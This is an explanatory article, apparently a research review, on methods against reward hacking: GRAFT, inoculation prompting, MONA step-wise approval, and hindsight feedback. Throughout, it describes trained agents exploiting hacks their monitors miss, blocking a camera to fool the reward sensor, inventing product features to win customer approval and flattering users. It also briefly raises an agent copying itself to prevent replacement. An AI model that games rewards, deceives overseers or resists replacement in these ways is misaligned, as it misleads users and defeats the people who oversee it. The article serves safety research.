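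Before training, the developers add two groups of new parameters, called adapters, to the model and freeze the original ones. The "retain" adapter is meant to learn wanted behaviour, and the "forget" adapter unwanted behaviour. Both are active while the agent works on the task. Training updates both adapters unless the monitor flags the run, in which case it updates only the forget adapter, with double strength. The developers also train the model on other runs with only the retain adapter active, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter, which they delete before releasing the model.

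In the main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned a solution and a test, and got full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could hack the reward in three ways, and the monitor recognized only one of them. After some preparatory training, the model hacked in 4.7% of runs.

Training on the reward alone led to detectable hacking in most runs. A penalty eliminated the detectable hack, but the model then used a hack the monitor could not detect in about 26% of runs. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of runs before the researchers deleted the adapters. Afterwards, it almost never hacked in any way, and its solve rate on problems where hacking was impossible was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When the researchers added and deleted the same adapters but ignored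 the monitor, about 22% of runs still contained a hack.

It is not obvious why the deletion also prevents hacks that the monitor misses, since those runs update both adapters. In the main experiment, the model already earned the reward through the detectable hack, so finding others would have added little. Ward and colleagues suggest two further explanations, with only limited evidence for either. The forget adapter may make undetected hacks so likely that training on them changes the retain adapter little, or it may absorb a larger share of each update.

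The researchers also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, in six artificial environments. In one of them, the model earned 1 point for correctly answering a question such as what colour a banana is, plus 0.1 for each of four unnecessary words it included. The monitor recognized only three of these words, and when trained with a penalty, the model learned to use the fourth consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method the researchers tested, though here they combined it with limited training on a penalty.

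In a third test, a 32-billion-parameter model learned coding tasks by imitating recorded runs. Half of these runs contained hacking, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When instructed to hack on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked in roughly 30% of them. GRAFT thus strongly suppressed hacking, although a developer may not want a model that ignores such an instruction. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the benefit of GRAFT was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

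GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the agent starts to hack on every run, no good runs remain to reinforce, and some useful skills may end up in the forget adapter, which the developers delete. The method also fails if what this adapter learns from detected hacks does not carry over to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on models of up to eight billion parameters and on tasks with a single answer. Their monitors followed simple rules, and they chose settings in which penalties were known to fail. Anthropic has described a related method that stores potentially dangerous knowledge in removable compartments, but had not applied it to any of its production models.

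GRAFT and MONA address different weaknesses. In the number puzzle, the model writes the solution and the test in one answer, so the hack takes a single step and MONA would not prevent it. GRAFT needs a monitor that catches some of the hacks, but MONA can remove the incentive for a multi-step hack even if no monitor has caught it.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method based on a similar idea. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and later removes the instruction. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour more likely, there is less pressure during training to strengthen the model's own tendency towards it. The method doesn't need a monitor during training, but the developer has to know roughly which behaviour to describe.

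Ward and colleagues compared inoculation prompting, using the best of several instructions, with GRAFT on the number puzzle. Inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT. When only half of the puzzles allowed hacking, the two methods performed equally well. In the test with the 32-billion-parameter model, inoculation prompting also kept hacking below about 5% when nobody asked the model to hack.

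The method may also limit how far the harm spreads. *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, a summary of research on how learning to hack can lead to wider misbehaviour, lists the method as one of three effective countermeasures. The other two are preventing the hacking, for instance with penalties and better tests, and making safety training more varied.

Inoculation prompting and GRAFT both let the money-making agent hack during training and are meant to protect only the finished model. This does no harm in a simulation, but if the agent trained with real email accounts, it could send ransomware to real people long before anyone removed the instruction or deleted the adapter.

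### When a repair costs less than switching

A penalty takes less work than MONA if a program can recognize every relevant violation, as in Shen's repair task. For the money-making agent, a program might be able to check trades against a fixed list of permitted ones, but it could hardly recognize fraud in general.

If the monitor misses some violations, a repair can still be the better choice as long as training is isolated and somebody can examine the finished agent. The developer could use one monitor in training and keep a second, independent monitor out of training. Hochberg proposes comparing two such monitors to find out whether a patch has stopped the misbehaviour or only hidden it. If the training monitor's alarms decline but the independent monitor's do not, the developer should stop relying on the penalty. GRAFT or inoculation prompting would then be worth trying before MONA, especially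 for single-step hacks.

The advice to repair first no longer holds when an undetected violation could cause irreversible damage, or when the agent could prevent its own replacement, for example by copying itself to other computers. Farquhar and colleagues expect that developers of such systems will have to assume that some important hacks escape detection or repair. They think MONA may then be necessary but not sufficient. Because MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, the developer of the money-making agent should also withhold real accounts and real money until the agent has passed independent tests.

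## A camera-blocking agent in a grid world: what step-wise approval costs

The coding and loan agents acted in only two steps, so those experiments could compare MONA only with full outcome-based training. In a third experiment, Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues gave an agent up to 50 steps, tried optimization horizons between these two extremes, and varied the accuracy of the approval. The task is a toy problem based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent interferes with the sensor its reward depends on.

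### The grid, the camera and the reward

The agent moves on a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. Each episode starts from a random arrangement in which no box touches an edge and both boxes can reach the hole. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step.

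The designers want only one box in the hole, and they rely on the camera to stop the agent after the first. But the agent can block the camera's view by pushing one box into the bottom row. It can then push the other box into the hole without ending the episode, and push the blocking box in afterwards. The researchers measured true performance with a second reward, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box in the hole and −1 for each further box.

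Suppose an honest run takes 10 steps and a camera-blocking run takes 25.

| | Honest run | Camera-blocking run |
|---|---|---|
| **Boxes in the hole** | 1 | 2 |
| **Observed return** | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 |
| **Return under the hidden reward, with the same step penalty** | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode has only 50. Even a blocking run that used all 50 steps would earn 1.50, more than any honest run can earn. But pushing a box in front of the camera brings an immediate penalty of 0.01 and leads to a reward only many steps later, so the agent learns to do it only if training credits the later reward to that step.

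### Approval in the grid

The researchers calculated approval instead of asking an overseer for it. They found the best policy for the hidden reward and used its expected future reward as the approval.

If the quickest honest finish is 10 steps away, a useful move leaves 9 steps and gets an approval of 0.91. After the step penalty, MONA's reward for the move is 0.90. A move that begins to block the camera and leaves the honest finish 11 steps away gets an approval of 0.89 and a reward of 0.88, so MONA favours the useful move. Outcome-based training favours blocking because it compares the returns of the complete runs, which are 0.90 for the honest run and 1.75 for the blocking run.

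If designers could write down the hidden reward for a real task, they would train on it. Exact approval therefore tests the training method under the best possible conditions, and in practice developers would have to use less accurate approval.

### An adjustable horizon

Between MONA and outcome-based training there is a range of methods that credit rewards from a limited number of later steps. Farquhar and colleagues define them by an objective in which the policy maximizes

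$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)\right]+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1}).$$

The sum covers the environment's rewards from the present step *i* to step *i* + *M*, and approval stands in for everything after that. With *M* = 0, the sum includes only the present reward, essentially as in MONA. In the grid experiments, the researchers counted the present step as part of the horizon, so a horizon of 1 there means MONA and a horizon of 50 means outcome-based training. They also added approval to the reward of every step within the horizon, not only at its end.

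A discount factor also reduces the influence of later rewards, but gradually, whereas a fixed horizon gives full weight to rewards within the horizon and none to those beyond it.

Limiting how far ahead training counts rewards does not completely remove the influence of more distant rewards. Suppose training credits each action with rewards up to five steps ahead. Rewards up to ten steps from now can then shape the action the agent will take five steps from now, and that later action affects what the present one leads to. Farquhar and colleagues find the result hard to predict, but expect it to be less harmful than optimizing directly for distant rewards.

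Most of the grid experiments used value iteration instead of learning by trial and error. Value iteration computes the highest reward the agent can obtain from each state with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on. Stopping after a chosen number of rounds gives the best behaviour over that many steps, so the results don't depend on which strategies an agent happened to try.

### How the horizon and noise affect the agent

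With exact approval and a horizon of 1, the agent pushed one box into the hole and did not block the camera. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. In their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that a longer horizon trades safety for performance, but only to some extent.

The agent performs worse when approval is inaccurate. The researchers added normally distributed random errors to the approval, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of up to 0.9. These errors are very large compared with the differences in value between good and bad moves. If two moves differ in value by 0.02 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the better move gets the higher estimate only about 52% of the time. Approval this noisy can still help the agent avoid a blunder that leaves neither box able to reach the hole, because such a blunder lowers the value by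 more than 1.

As the approval got noisier, the one-step agent did what the designers wanted less consistently, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. A longer horizon helps because it includes the real reward for the first box. In the example above, the agent needs a horizon of 10 to include the reward for an honest run and 25 to include the reward for the second box, so any horizon from 10 to 24 is long enough for the task but too short for the complete hack. Even with large errors in the approval, the researchers found horizons at which the agent performed well without hacking.

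The width of this safe range depends on how much longer the hack takes than the honest task. In a modified version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. Enlarging the grid, up to seven by seven squares, lengthened both the task and the hack, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

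A developer would have trouble finding this range in practice. The researchers could count how often each agent hacked, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise estimating conservatively how complicated a hack might be. The same uncertainty makes it hard to know how large a single step can safely be.

In another experiment, the agent received no approval. It needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Presumably some of the random errors in the approval favoured moves that block the camera. Poor approval can therefore be worse for safety than none, which qualifies the paper's claim that imperfect foresight is good enough.

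Random errors are also a generous model of a human overseer, whose mistakes would follow a pattern. For example, an honest agent may push a box into the bottom row on its way to the hole, and a camera-blocking agent starts by doing the same. An overseer who had forgotten about the camera would approve of both moves. The noise experiment does not cover errors like this, which are tied to the hack itself.

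### Unlearning a hack

The researchers repeated the comparison with small neural networks trained by trial and error with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Averaged over ten trials of each method, the results agreed with those from value iteration. MONA with exact approval led to the intended behaviour, and outcome-based training led to hacking.

In these runs, MONA could have prevented hacking either by steering the agent away from ever trying the hack or by not reinforcing the hack when the agent did try it.

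To separate the two explanations, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, so the agent tried the hack from the start. MONA still removed the hack, and the agent learned to push in a single box after about as many training steps as an agent starting from scratch. All three trials gave similar results.

This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards. It also suggests that a developer who finds a multi-step hack in a finished agent might be able to continue training with MONA instead of starting over. But the approval was exact and the network was small, and a large language model might not unlearn a hack as easily.

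### When perfect approval is optimal

The theorem that MONA is optimal with perfect approval takes approval to be the expected future reward under an optimal policy. MONA then chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[v_{\pi^*}(s_{i+1})\big],$$

where *π\** is an optimal policy and the function *v* gives the total reward that this policy can expect from the next state onwards. An agent that planned the entire task would make exactly the same comparison, because the best action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and best possible future. Repeating the choice in every state produces an optimal policy, even though training never credits a later reward to an earlier step.

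The proof assumes that approval is correct for every action in every state, and that training finds the best action each time. It shows that a one-step horizon does not by itself limit what an agent can achieve. Any loss of performance must come from errors in the approval or from imperfect training.

The policy is optimal only for the reward that the approval predicts. If the researchers had calculated perfect approval from the observed reward in Camera Dropbox, the approval would have included the value of the second box, and the MONA agent would have blocked the camera. They avoided this by calculating approval from the hidden reward.

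### Doing at least as well as an expert

No overseer knows the optimal policy for a difficult task, so the second result starts from an expert who may be far from optimal. Approval is now the reward that the expert could expect to earn by taking over from the next state. The paper proves that

$$V_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s)\geq V_{\pi}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where *π* is the expert's policy and each *V* is the total reward a policy can expect from state *s*.

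Suppose the expert would take 12 steps to push a box into the hole, which earns 0.88. A different first move leads to a position from which the expert would need only 9 more steps, for a total of 10 and a return of 0.90. An agent that imitates the expert perfectly would still earn 0.88, while a MONA agent compares the possible first moves and chooses the better one. It can make this comparison in every state, and where no move is better than the expert's, it can do what the expert would have done.

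Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a zero-step improvement on the expert and MONA as a one-step improvement. Outcome-based training typically earns more reward than either because it isn't limited by an expert's ability.

This theorem also assumes that training is perfect and approval is exact. Exact approval requires the overseer to know how well the expert would do from every state the agent might reach, including states the expert has never seen. The theorem also compares observed rewards. If the expert would unknowingly complete a hack from some position, approval for reaching that position is high, and MONA trains the agent to go there, as happened with the frozen model in the loan experiment.

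### Why a shorter horizon guarantees nothing

An extra step of horizon does not always give the agent a higher return. If it did, a developer could shorten the horizon until distant hacks were out of reach. In the paper's simple counterexample, an agent chooses once, to go up or down, and then receives three rewards in a row.

| Choice | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
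| **Up** | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| **Down** | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent compares 1 for going up with −1 for going down. It goes up, which happens to give the best total, 91. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −9 for going up with 9 for going down, so it goes down and ends up with −91. With a horizon of three steps, it goes up again.

The example has no approval, no discounting, and a deliberately misleading second reward, but otherwise assumes nothing unusual. A horizon that covers the whole task always gives the highest return, but a longer horizon that still falls short of the whole task can give a worse result than a shorter one.

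Now suppose the reward of 100 comes from a hack. The one-step agent takes the path to the hack because the first step gives a reward of 1, though the reward of 100 does not affect its choice. The two-step agent avoids the hack. Proving that a short horizon rules out long hacks would require assuming that such coincidences do not occur in the tasks the agent will face, which nobody can check for an agent that works in the real world.

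The same thing could happen in the grid. An agent with a horizon of 15 steps cannot plan the whole 25-step hack. But if a sensible-looking move leaves a box in front of the camera and the second reward is then only 15 steps away, the agent can plan the rest of the hack.

### What Move 37 would have earned

Camera Dropbox can show how much noisy approval hurts performance, but not how much performance suffers when the overseer fails to understand a strategy. This is because exact approval already identifies every good move, and people already know the best way to push a box into a hole.

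AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players, is a better illustration. Google DeepMind (2026) puts the chance of the move being used at 1 in 10,000, and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. If top players had supplied the approval for each move, they would probably have scored this one badly. The eventual win could have made up for the low score under outcome-based training, but not under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

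Their blog post compares the strategies people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided, aims to enlarge the lit area. MONA trains the agent to have no incentive to leave that area, so the agent forgoes the good strategies outside it as well as the bad ones.

The overseer can reduce this loss by hearing the agent's explanation of an action before judging it. If AlphaGo could have explained in advance what the stone would be good for, a panel might have approved the move. MONA then rules out only strategies whose merits the overseer cannot see even with an explanation. But the agent could also win approval for a bad action by explaining it persuasively, which is a single-step hack.

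In Go, the score is perfect, so there is no reason to accept even this loss. The decision is harder when the score is imperfect and some of the baffling strategies with high scores are real discoveries. Suppose an agent could learn 100 such strategies, of which 90 are discoveries worth 1 each and 10 are hacks. Giving up all 100 is worthwhile if the average hack does more than 9 units of damage. An attack on a hospital's computers could easily do that much damage, but a bad trading strategy in a simulation would not.

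Nobody can do this calculation accurately for a real agent, because it requires knowing how many of the strategies nobody understands are hacks. That number can't be worked out from the drop in observed reward, which includes both the hacks and the discoveries the agent failed to learn. A good test kept out of training can help where one exists, as in the coding experiment.

### When a model has to learn the approval

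People cannot judge millions of steps, so even for an agent far weaker than AlphaGo, a model would have to learn to give approval from a limited number of examples. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath tried this in the grid world.

Heath trained two simple classifiers on individual moves, each recorded with the state and the time. One predicted the probability that the agent would do the intended task, and the other the probability that it would hack. The approval for a move was the first probability minus the second. In some versions, Heath also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match how often the predicted behaviour occurs.

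| | Outcome-based training | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended behaviour** | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| **Hacking** | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Neither** | 0.7% | 0.1% | About 88% |

The first two columns come from data that the MONA researchers released with their code. Heath read the rates from these data without repeating the training, so the figures confirm what the original runs produced but are not an independent replication.

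The last column is from Heath's own training, with a horizon of 1 and calibrated classifiers trained on 512 examples. The agent never hacked, but it also rarely did its job. Its average return under the true reward was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 of an agent that wanders for 50 steps without pushing in any box. Other versions of learned approval did not lead to strong hacking either, and their main problem was also that the agent failed at the task.

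The experiment is too small to show that learned approval keeps MONA safe or that it makes MONA nearly useless. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. If each training step is one move, the best run of 1,536 steps amounted to about 31 full-length episodes. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers. Most configurations also had only one run, so chance may have had a large effect on the rates.

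This agent had little opportunity to hack. It seldom managed to push in even one box, and hacking requires pushing two past a blocked camera, which takes more skill. Heath thinks the classifiers' signal may have been too weak to train any coherent behaviour, in which case the absence of hacking is not evidence that MONA prevents it. Runs of the original length with different random seeds would show whether hacking stays at zero once the agent is competent.

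The second classifier also has to learn from examples that somebody has already recognized as hacks. These are easy to get in a grid world, where a program can count the boxes in the hole. A developer who turns to MONA because hacks might go unnoticed would not have reliable examples, and would have to train the model on people's judgements of which steps seem useful.

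## Advice and forecasts: when results come late or never

A customer who has just talked to a shopping assistant knows whether the conversation was pleasant, but not whether the television will do what the assistant promised. The customer will find out after delivery, so a developer could wait for that result, or simulate it, before rating the advice. The case for step-wise approval is therefore weak here. It is stronger for a forecast about the next thirty years, because nobody will know the result in time to train on it.

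### A shopping assistant that knows more than the customer

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. RLHF is already close to step-wise approval, because people usually judge an answer before acting on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how RLHF affects an assistant whose users cannot check its claims.

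Their main test was a simulated shop where each customer could buy one of three products or nothing. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant saw each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features. The researchers built similar tests for restaurant recommendations and online courses.

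A score called true utility measures the customer's actual benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the customer's requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, a customer who needed 8K resolution could choose from three televisions. Two had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, so buying them would score 1 and 0.77. The third cost $1,010, and its resolution was unspecified. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the third television had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, and the customer bought it.

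### Feedback before and after the purchase

During training, a language model with 70 billion parameters played the customers. To give immediate feedback, it read conversations with the assistants of two shops and chose the service it found more satisfactory. To give hindsight feedback, it first decided what to buy, then received a report from a simulator, also a language model, on how the purchase turned out, and then compared the two services. The simulator usually reported only whether the purchased product met the requirement, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight.

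Each training set contained 10,000 comparisons. In the shop, a seven-billion-parameter assistant trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. That utility would result if about 86% of customers bought something unsuitable and the rest got the best deal. When the assistant was trained on partial hindsight instead, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18.

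The researchers then recruited 200 people to make imaginary purchases, half with each kind of assistant. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

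| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the result** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after the result** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by 0.05, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size, while the second ratings differ by 1.06. A developer who collected only the first ratings could not have told which assistant was misleading its customers.

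The study simplified the situation by giving participants a requirement and never having them use a product. The training feedback also came from a model instead of people. In a separate check, the model's preference between two shops matched that of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about once in 18 tries. But the human study tested the finished assistants on people, so its main result doesn't depend on that check.

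### Why seeing the result removes the reward for lying

Liang and colleagues explain the difference by whose beliefs determine the rating. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback estimate

$$V_{\text{before}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{after}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, such as which features the products have, and *U(s)* is the benefit the customer would get from acting on the advice in that state. The customer's beliefs after the conversation are *b*, and the simulator's beliefs are *P*. The assistant can change *b* by what it says, but it cannot change *P* if the simulator never reads the conversation.

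Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the available models has it. An honest assistant says so, the customer buys nothing, and the benefit is 0. A dishonest assistant makes the customer 90% sure that the cheapest model has 8K. The customer then expects a benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it, so immediate feedback favours the lie. The actual benefit is −1, so hindsight feedback, given after the customer learns the truth, favours honesty.

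The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this. True utility was 0.12 when the simulator was the small assistant's own underlying model, compared with 0.18 when it was the large model. A weak simulator makes mistakes, but the assistant's words don't cause them. The assistant could still learn to exploit a mistake that the simulator makes regularly.

Partial hindsight also leaves room for deception about anything the result does not reveal. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the assistant trained on hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and the racks were adjustable, so the result did not expose the false claim. The purchase had a true utility of 0.81, and the extra $180 the customer spent would not have affected the feedback.

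### Sycophancy as a single-step hack

A model can make a false claim about a television in a single answer, and the customer's approval rewards it immediately, so shortening the optimization horizon cannot remove that reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give sycophancy as an example of a hack that MONA cannot solve. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessive agreement, flattery or validation.

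Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. If humans approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the work, Cheng (2025), reports that participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted those models more and were more inclined to use them again. An overseer who shared these preferences would give high approval to the harmful answers.

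Approval can also reflect something unrelated to the effect of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred advice from an AI, but neither kind changed what they did when their choices carried incentives. Their confidence in their decisions also did not differ significantly between those who received AI advice, human advice or no advice.

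Single-step hacks can add up to serious harm over a long conversation. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings of single sessions favour agreement and reassurance over longer-term outcomes. It cites a user whose late-night speculation with a chatbot grew over several days into an all-consuming story, while they slept and ate worse. This kind of decline can happen without a multi-step strategy, because MONA reinforces each reassuring answer if that answer earns approval on its own.

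Hindsight is harder to provide for personal advice than for a purchase such as a television. The damage to a friendship may take months to show, and the user may blame the friend. The strong RLHS result concerns false statements about facts that a purchase soon reveals, while the results on sycophancy are modest. On a benchmark that measures how much a model's answers shift when the user's stated preferences change, the shift was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

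### Collecting real results

A developer can also wait for real consequences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE. It prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, then monitors for a related event, such as an email confirming a hotel booking. When it detects one, it prompts them to say whether the conversation influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently.

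Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which led to a second assessment. Most changes in trust were downward, and participants attributed them to checking outside sources or reconsidering their options, rather than to the passage of time alone.

This is weak evidence that immediate ratings are too high. The change in trust had a p-value of 0.045, and the questionnaire covered six qualities. If the researchers tested all six separately and nothing had really changed, there was about a 26% chance that at least one p-value would fall below 0.05, assuming the tests were independent. The study is more useful for showing how hard it is to collect later ratings. Even with software to detect suitable moments, about three in five conversations never produced a second rating, and collecting the others required access to people's email and browsing.

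### The case against hindsight in long tasks

Farquhar and colleagues argue that the hindsight feedback in RLHS brings back multi-step hacking, as it did in the loan experiment with the frozen model. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to keep approval independent of results and to address single-step hacks in other ways, such as scalable oversight.

In both the loan experiment and the shop, the trained model writes a text, someone else uses it to make a decision, and the result of that decision determines the reward. Hindsight caused discrimination in the loan experiment because the score rewarded the use of a forbidden factor. In the shop it caused honesty, because the score depended on whether the product had the feature the customer needed, so an assistant that steered customers towards a high score was helping them.

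The assistant in the shop also couldn't affect the result, because it couldn't change a television's resolution and its work ended before the customer found out what the resolution was. In a long task, however, the agent may influence the evidence that people later use to judge it.

For example, an agent might manage a family's savings and write the monthly statements, and the family could rate the agent's investments at the end of the year. But if the agent buys assets that have no market price, it can estimate their value itself, and generous estimates make the purchases look successful. Hindsight feedback would then reinforce both the purchases and the estimates. An overseer who judged each purchase beforehand might not suspect the scheme, but would have no particular reason to prefer assets without a market price.

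The objection by Liang and colleagues is therefore stronger for short exchanges that lead to a clear result, while the reply by Farquhar and colleagues is stronger for long tasks in which the agent keeps acting. A long conversation can belong to either group. If a travel assistant answers twenty questions and the customer then takes the trip, the trip is still a good test of the advice, provided the assistant does not also write the reviews used to judge it.

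Helping overseers judge better could weaken the objection even in short exchanges. The simulated customers were poor overseers because they could not see the product information. A reviewer who could see it would notice a false claim about resolution immediately, and using that reviewer's approval would be compatible with MONA. Hindsight is most valuable when the relevant fact is not recorded anywhere, such as whether a student will find a course useful.

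### Tasks with no result to wait for

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organization Ought, starts with tasks whose results are expensive or impossible to collect, such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, advising on policy and doing AI alignment research. In the post, supervising process means judging a system by whether each part of its work is the right thing to do, without optimizing it for the final result. This is narrower than process supervision in general and close to step-wise approval.

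The post's short-term argument is that machine learning improves fastest where results arrive quickly, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in short conversations. If developers rely on results, AI will become better at predicting what an action leads to in 30 minutes than in 30 years. Supervising the process could make AI useful for questions whose results take longer to arrive, too.

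The long-term argument is that developers cannot write down a goal such as avoiding every side effect they would dislike if they understood it, so they use measures that only partly distinguish what seems good from what is good. As systems become more capable, they will eventually find it easier to raise some of these measures by interfering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by producing good results. The MONA paper later made a similar argument about multi-step hacks.

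Simulation does not easily fill the gap. For an evaluator with a limited view of the future, Liang and colleagues prove that the visible difference in benefit between two ways of acting differs from the full difference by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where *N* is the number of steps the evaluator sees, *γ* is the discount factor and the other two symbols are the highest and lowest possible reward per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and *γ* is 0.9, the total benefit can be at most 10, and seeing 50 steps leaves an error of at most 0.05. If *γ* is 0.99, because distant effects matter almost as much as near ones, the total can reach 100 and the same view leaves an error of up to 60. A simulation of a policy therefore has to run for a very long time and remain accurate throughout. Simulating a purchase only requires knowing one fact about a television.

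### Breaking a question into parts people can judge

Ought sees the fundamental problem as reducing a long task to short ones that make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or judge each one. The post compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though nobody had observed the same deployment before.

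Its main example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reader first clarifies the question, then searches for studies. The reader keeps a study only if it addresses the question, is a randomized trial or an analysis of several trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. The reader then summarizes the remaining studies or, if there are none, relaxes the question and starts again.

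Training an agent that reviews studies on a rating of its finished report would encourage a multi-step hack. Reports with a clear conclusion may get better ratings, and the agent could reach one by choosing a bias threshold that excludes studies that conflict with it. Under step-wise approval, the overseer judges the threshold before anyone knows which conclusion it will produce. The only loss is that the final rating no longer influences training, and because that rating is just someone's opinion, the loss is smaller than in tasks with a real result.

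The method still depends on many judgements. Reviewing 20 studies with three checks each takes 60 judgements, and an overseer who is right 98% of the time would get all 60 right in only about 30% of reviews. Random mistakes may do little harm, since wrongly excluding one study out of 20 seldom changes the conclusion. Consistent mistakes are worse, as when an overseer who believes in iron supplements keeps excusing the flaws of favourable studies. An agent trained on that overseer's approval would learn to present those studies first, and no later result would correct the overseer or the agent.

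The later work on mathematics partly tests whether dividing a task helps. People could judge the steps of school problems, but DeepSeek found steps in general reasoning hard to define and check. These difficulties arose in a field with known answers, and they are likely to be greater in policy advice, because the effects of a tax and a subsidy may depend on each other, and an overseer who approves each analysis separately could miss this.

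One reader of the post argued that a complex process is not obviously easier to understand or make safe than a system optimized for a known result, so people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the result. Another expected developers to face strong pressure to optimize the whole system for its results anyway. Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves note that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced more structured ones and performed much better.

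They also describe a compromise for an agent that advises a business. People would first select the actions that look good in advance, and the choice among those would then depend on predicted long-term results. This limits the agent to actions that someone considers reasonable, but a hack among them can still get the best prediction, as could happen with a prediction market in the loan task.

### Whether the step or the result is easier to fake

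An imperfect outcome score does not by itself justify step-wise approval, because the overseer's judgement of a step may be even easier to manipulate. It is more useful to compare how much each kind of feedback rewards the same bad behaviour. The figures below come from the television example above and from the loan and coding tasks, where the overseer noticed nothing wrong with the step. Their scales differ, so only their signs can be compared.

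| Bad behaviour | Advantage over honest behaviour when judged at the time | Advantage once the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Inventing a product feature** | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| **Hinting at an applicant's nationality** | 0 | +0.6 |
| **Writing tests that are too easy** | 0 | +0.3 |

The shopping assistant should learn from results, but the other two agents should not get credit for results in the earlier step. All three outcome scores are imperfect; even the shop's hindsight feedback missed the overpriced dishwasher.

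A developer can estimate the first column before training by having overseers rate honest and deliberately misleading versions of the same step. If the misleading versions get higher ratings, the overseers need more information or help before anyone trains on their approval. For a long-range forecast, the second column stays empty. The developer can still run the same test on older questions whose answers are now known, as long as neither the overseers nor the model has seen them.

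## A general computer-using agent: step size, judges and lost performance

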